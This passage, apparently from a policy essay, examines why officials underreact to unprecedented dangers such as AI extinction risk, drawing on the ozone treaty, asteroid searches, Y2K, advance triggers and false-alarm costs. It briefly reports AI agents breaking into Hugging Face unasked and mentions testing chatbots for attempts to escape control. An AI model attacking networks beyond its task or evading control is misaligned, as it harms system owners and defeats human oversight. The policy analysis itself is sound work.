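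The absurdity heuristic is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for three of the six responses, and no bias is needed to explain the other three. The episode offers almost no test of scope insensitivity, because nobody stated what they would pay to reduce the risk. Hickenlooper's letter covers energy bills, farmers' water and catastrophic incidents within a few lines, but he was more likely listing the worries of different groups than giving them similar weight, since he attributes them to families, farmers and AI experts.

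### Why this warning moved legislators

Warnings of extinction had already appeared in the 2023 statement and in surveys of AI researchers. Coxon's post contained no new experiments or data, but it set off a much faster response in Congress.

The resignation post made a better story because an employee of a young company had given up money to speak, he named a date within a few years, and his colleagues agreed with him under their own names. The availability heuristic probably helped, since a researcher who resigns is easier to picture than a survey median. The post may also have made the subject safer to discuss for legislators who had privately taken the risk seriously. That would explain how dozens of legislators spoke up within days, but confirming it would require evidence of their earlier private opinions.

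As evidence about the danger itself, one resignation is worth little. Suppose that the leading companies employ 2,000 researchers, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in a given year with a warning of extinction even if no danger exists. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999^2000 = 0.86

If the danger is real, the chance of seeing such a resignation is at most 1, so seeing one multiplies the odds of danger by at most 1/0.86, or about 1.16. That would raise an estimate of 1 per cent to roughly 1.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a resignation from a smaller or quieter workforce would be more informative. The agreement of Coxon's colleagues adds some evidence, but less than independent witnesses would, because they work together and read the same arguments. Coxon's willingness to give up his equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could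 still be wrong.

Legislators also had new evidence from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the ability of AI agents to damage computer networks, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A break-in is much more informative to officials than a resignation, because it shows AI agents doing harm that nobody had asked them to do. That harm was still far short of extinction, and the two senators claimed only that agents could wreak havoc on computer infrastructure.

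The order of events helps separate the two causes. The break-in came about two months before Coxon's post, but the rush of proposals began after the post. If legislators had been responding to the evidence alone, most should have acted in the summer. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) also linked the growing calls for rules to the researchers' warnings, while noting that they followed the hacks. But some of the delay was ordinary, because Congress is away for much of August and investigators needed time to establish what the agents had done.

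Most plausibly, the break-in gave legislators a good reason for concern, and Coxon's story determined which week they voiced it. They could propose bills that members had already written. Concern that depended only on the story should have faded quickly. In late November Democratic senators were still debating how to regulate AI early in the new Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). On 4 December Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) again cited unauthorized cyberattacks by AI among the reasons for concern, and did not mention Coxon in its opening account. This supports the view that the evidence mattered, but only modestly, because an election victory had also given Democrats a reason to keep talking about AI.

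## Correcting for the biases

Governments sometimes act before a disaster. They agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, searched for dangerous asteroids and fixed the year-2000 bug in their computers. These cases help show which remedies for inaction might work and how much of that inaction can be explained by bias.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut CFCs by half in stages.

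They did so on weak evidence. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no clear ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s, but most researchers treated this "hole" as an anomaly because their models had not predicted it. According to Benedick, programmers had even set satellite computers to reject readings that far below the expected range. People can thus build the assumption that conditions will stay the same into the instruments meant to warn them.

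Several members of Ronald Reagan's cabinet opposed a strong treaty. In May 1987, *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), by one of the president's economic advisers, set out the costs and benefits in a single paragraph. Freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20 per cent would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people alive or born by 2075. Moore valued this at about $1.3 trillion, roughly 100 times the highest cost estimate of $13 billion. A further 30 per cent cut would prevent 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion. Both figures come to about $1.3 million per death after discounting, so Moore's valuation rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of deaths prevented (an elasticity of almost exactly 1).

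In June Reagan approved every position that the State Department and the EPA had recommended. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits Moore's analysis with swaying some officials, but calls Reagan's own change of mind something of a mystery. Secretary of State George Shultz had lobbied hard for the treaty, and a scandal over arms sales to Iran had weakened the conservatives who opposed it. American companies had accepted international controls the year before. Reagan had also had skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985, so he had personal experience of one of the harms the treaty was meant to prevent.

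Once the treaty guaranteed a market for substitutes, companies developed them sooner and more cheaply than expected. In September 2026 the ozone hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). But NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed that year's greater loss to the weather and reported that the long-term recovery was still on track.

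### Asteroids and the year 2000

A NASA group proposed a systematic search for large asteroids in 1992, when many people still found the subject funny. Two years later, astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it met that goal slightly late. None of those it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In September 2022 NASA's DART mission, which cost about $325 million, deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across. The collision shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

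NASA's early search for asteroids was probably too small, judged by the deaths it could be expected to prevent. An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. If such an impact killed a quarter of humanity, the expected loss for a country of 340 million would be 170 lives a year, valued at about $2.2 billion. A search that let governments prevent even one in a hundred of those deaths would be worth about $22 million a year. For much of the 2000s, NASA spent about $4 million a year on the search.

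The year 2000 bug may have produced the opposite error. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned about this since the 1970s, but most organizations started large repairs only in the late 1990s. The US government spent about $8.5 billion, and the whole country about $100 billion. President Bill Clinton put John Koskinen in charge of the federal effort, and Congressman Stephen Horn published grades for each agency's progress.

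Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the money spent on Year 2000 repairs was wasted, because countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries used software that others had already paid to correct, and often depended less on computers. Both sides are probably partly right, since a bank or power company had good reason to test its main systems in advance, but many offices could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

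### What the successes imply

These three efforts show that bias does not always prevent action on unprecedented dangers. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2011) argues that perceived costs and benefits explain why the United States adopted the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In a reply published with the article, Daniel Magraw objects that this downplays other differences between the two problems and that governments may act for reasons beyond costs and benefits. The Reagan administration dismissed the EPA's climate forecast in 1983 but accepted the agency's advice on ozone four years later, which supports Sunstein's explanation. The officials presumably had much the same biases in both cases, but protecting ozone was far cheaper.

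However, even a strongly biased official may fund prevention if its benefits far exceed its cost. Suppose an official underestimates a danger tenfold. If prevention is worth 100 times its cost, as Moore calculated, it will seem to be worth ten times its cost and the official will still pay for it. But the official will refuse prevention worth five times its cost, because it will seem to be worth only half of what it costs. Biases of this kind should therefore do the most damage when prevention is worthwhile but not an obvious bargain. The $10 billion programme considered earlier was worth more than 400 times its cost at a 1 per cent risk, so only an official who underestimated the danger more than 400-fold would refuse it. Such an official has probably rejected the whole argument, either after studying it or because it sounded absurd.

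The responses to the Y2K bug, asteroids and ozone depletion show what made action easier, although three successes chosen in hindsight cannot show how often bias prevents it. Anyone could test a computer for the Y2K bug by setting its clock forward, and nobody could postpone the deadline. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead. Ozone loss could be measured, though only late, and a few companies made most of the chemicals that caused it. Warnings about AI have no agreed measure and no fixed date, so an adviser has to supply substitutes for both.

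### Presenting the evidence

The adviser's first job is to describe the danger so that officials notice how large and how uncertain it is. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how well people in government and development agencies handle uncertainty. They questioned 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 per cent were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or agency staff. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, saw new results and then revised their answers.

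Someone who reasons correctly gives more weight to precise results. In the simplest case,

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate)

*k* = *u*² ÷ (*u*² + *s*²)

where *u* is the uncertainty of the old estimate and *s* that of the new result, both measured as standard deviations. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with *u* equal to 1, and a study finds 4 points. If *s* is also 1, then *k* is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 3. If *s* is 3, then *k* is 0.1 and it should be only 2.2.

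Vivalt and Coville found that participants distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results and changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Together these errors could make them expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than they should, and the ranges they were 95 per cent sure of were 31 per cent too narrow. Bias did not differ significantly between the groups, although policymakers started out more confident than researchers and knew less about the programmes.

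Participants responded better to precision when they saw the sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval. An unprecedented disaster has no such sample, but an adviser can state how long the record is and what risks it can't rule out. For example, "eighty quiet years" could come with a note that they are compatible with a risk of 3 per cent a year. The experiment covered good news about aid programmes, so it doesn't show that officials overweight reassuring news about a danger. Putting the reassuring and alarming estimates on the same page is still sensible.

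Better evidence can change policy. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But letters are cheap and bring in money, which makes them much easier to accept than a programme to prevent extinction.

Most of these aids take an analyst a few days to prepare. Toma and Bell's calculator, which made officials more sensitive to scale, required only simple division. The main danger is false precision, because a guess looks more reliable once it is in a table. An adviser can reduce this danger by also giving the break-even probability. Officials then need only judge whether the risk is above 1 in 44,000, not whether it is 1 or 2 per cent.

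### Deciding in advance

An official who must judge each new warning from scratch can always find a reason to wait. An advance trigger is a rule, set before the danger appears, that commits an agency to a particular action when a particular sign occurs. For example, an international asteroid network issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. It applied this rule to the asteroid 2024 YR4 in January 2025.

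The 1977 US Clean Air Act worked in a similar way for ozone. It authorized the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger the public, so the agency did not need proof. By 1987, according to the National Security Archive, officials expected the courts to force the EPA to act if treaty talks failed. American industry would then have faced limits that its foreign competitors escaped, so the law gave the US a reason not to let the talks fail.

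Much of the experimental evidence comes from individuals. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that" and found that the plans helped people reach their goals, with a medium to large effect. Institutions can evade their own rules more easily. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but the deposit insurance fund still suffered heavy losses after 2008. Capital often fell only after a bank was already in serious trouble.

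A trigger for action on ozone would also have failed if it had depended on ozone loss, because it would have come into force too late. Benedick reports that chlorine over Antarctica rose from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to 2 without any visible effect, and then the ozone collapsed. A trigger based on chlorine could have worked. Similarly, a trigger for AI should probably depend on what a system can do in tests rather than on harm it has already caused.

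Institutions also need a way to revise a trigger, since nobody can foresee every sign that should count. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators created panels of experts to review the science regularly, and governments expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. The rule can also set a separate trigger for each step, such as making a vaccine and giving it to people. The US swine flu programme of 1976 did not separate those two steps.

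### Exercises and assigned critics

An exercise gives officials some experience of a disaster that has never happened. A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that health emergency exercises usually improve participants' knowledge and confidence, but researchers have seldom measured whether they improve the response to a real emergency. Exercises also take a lot of staff time. Cygnus involved 950 people over three days, or up to 2,850 working days.

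Most of that effort is wasted if nobody acts on the results. Each recommendation should therefore have a named owner, a deadline and an outside body that checks progress. The US Government Accountability Office publicly tracks its recommendations to federal agencies, and typically finds that agencies have carried out about three-quarters within four years. British officials did far worse after Cygnus, though the comparison is rough because some recommendations are much easier to carry out than others. Each owner also needs a budget, because without one they can do little except report delays.

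Exercises can only test the scenarios their organizers think of, so it helps to have someone argue that the plan is for the wrong disaster. Charles Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when someone criticized an expert's plan than when they received the plan alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that someone who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone assigned to disagree. Colleagues can dismiss an assigned critic as only doing a job. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up an office to challenge its own assessments, but Hamas still surprised it in 2023.

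An institution can reduce bias by recruiting a critic who already holds an unwelcome view and requiring a written reply to each of the critic's objections. This would cost little more than one salary. The critic should also challenge alarming advice, as Russell Alexander did over the swine flu vaccine.

### Longer terms and future generations

None of these methods gives a minister a reason to care about what happens after an election, but longer terms might. Argentina randomly assigned terms of different lengths to some of its legislators, and Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2011) found that those with longer terms worked harder, for example attending more sessions and introducing more bills. The study measured effort rather than prevention, and longer terms also make it harder for voters to remove a bad representative.

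In 2015, Wales passed a law creating a commissioner with a duty to future generations, who cannot vote. The commissioner serves for seven years, and the office costs roughly £1.5 million a year. The commissioner cannot overrule public bodies, but can review what they do and make recommendations, which they must follow unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner opposed a new motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, but she does not deserve all the credit because the road was also very expensive. The office did not fix pandemic planning either, since Hallett's inquiry found failings in all four of the UK's governments, including Wales's.

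Stronger offices may not survive. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. It did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post.

Governments can also protect future people through the rules for their economic calculations. DeCanio (2003) reports in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that officials working on the ozone treaty recognized that the economics depended on ethical judgements and adopted a principle of neutrality between generations. Such a rule needs no new office, but a later government can change it quietly.

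### Remedies proposed for AI

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews biases that might affect decisions about AI and proposes ways to correct them. These proposals overlap with the remedies above, but the evidence comes from other settings.

| Proposal | Bias it addresses | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans and clear, repeated warnings | Normalcy bias | Research on disaster response |
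| Compulsory estimates of how many people a decision affects | Scope insensitivity | Toma and Bell's decision aids, indirectly |
| Commitments by AI companies to act if a system gains a dangerous ability | Normalcy bias and scope insensitivity | Little direct evidence |
| Software that presents counterarguments | Seeking only evidence that agrees with one's beliefs | A study of decision-support software |
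| Written records of the reasons for each forecast | Hindsight bias | Laboratory experiments |
| Clear liability for harm | Leaving the problem to somebody else | Experiments with bystanders |

None of the six remedies has been tested on officials or companies making real decisions about AI, and Roy-Stang and Davies call for field trials. They found no remedy for framing effects, which is a serious gap because the wording of a briefing strongly affected politicians' choices about a disease outbreak.

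Liability is a weak deterrent against extinction because no court would be left to award damages, but it could still encourage companies to prevent smaller accidents with the same causes. The records and counterarguments need so few resources that institutions could try them at once. Roy-Stang and Davies also cite an experiment by Charness and colleagues (2010) on the Linda problem, in which 58 per cent of people answered incorrectly when they worked alone without payment. Paying people for correct answers reduced the error rate to 33 per cent, and the rate was about 17 per cent among people who could consult two others. Advisers could try both methods on detailed AI scenarios, although consultation helps less when everyone shares the same mistaken assumption.

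### Extinction or nearer harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI on six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Extinction scored lowest overall, though it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

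This is useful evidence about which messages people prefer, but it cannot show how many would act. One theme would have to come last even if all 18 messages persuaded people to sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, and the researchers work for advocacy and communications organizations. Their explanation is that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with abstract dangers, but they acknowledge that this has not been tested directly for AI. In their focus groups, people worried about their jobs tended to think of retraining rather than politics, which is a problem for the winning theme.

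The results apply even less to officials. Less than a year after the survey, Coxon's warning about extinction led dozens of members of Congress to call for action. The case was unusual because he resigned, but it shows that warnings about extinction are sometimes effective.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over more immediate harms will produce rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. An agency with the staff and legal power to test chatbots for harm to children, for example, could later test them for attempts to escape control. But the researchers accept that governments might stop at age limits, which would not reduce the risk of extinction.

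The ozone campaign had the advantage that skin cancer was a concrete harm people understood, and cutting CFCs would prevent it along with the less familiar damage. Job losses from AI are different, because a system that obeys its owners perfectly could still replace their workers. A campaign about jobs may therefore win measures that leave the risk of losing control of AI unchanged. An adviser who is worried about extinction should tell officials so and give the evidence, using nearer harms as examples where both have the same cause. Benedick insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, partly so that opponents could not use an exaggeration against it.

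### The price of false alarms

Each of these remedies makes action more likely, so each can also lead to too much of it. Suppose an agency faces 10,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real. It can respond to weak signs or wait for strong ones:

| | Acts on weak signs | Waits for strong signs |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 90 | 60 |
| Real dangers missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
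| Total cost if a disaster costs $100 billion | $1,585 billion | $4,159 billion |
| Total cost if a disaster costs $10 billion | $685 billion | $559 billion |

The totals assume that each response costs $1 billion and always works. Acting on weak signs is much cheaper when disasters are very large, even though more than five in six alarms are false. For smaller disasters, waiting is better.

Lost trust can reverse the first result. If people tire of false alarms and more than about 29 per cent of responses to real dangers fail, waiting becomes cheaper than responding to weak signs for $100 billion disasters. Research on whether people stop listening is mixed. South Carolinians kept heeding hurricane warnings after a false alarm in 1996, but Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings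 had been false.

Forecasters can protect trust by explaining beforehand how an estimate is likely to change. The chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent in February 2025 and fell almost to zero within days. Astronomers had expected something like this. If an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earths long that includes the Earth, the chance of a hit is about 1 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 32 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. When the line shortens again and no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. People who had heard this explanation could see the drop as the result of good measurement rather than proof that the warning had been foolish.
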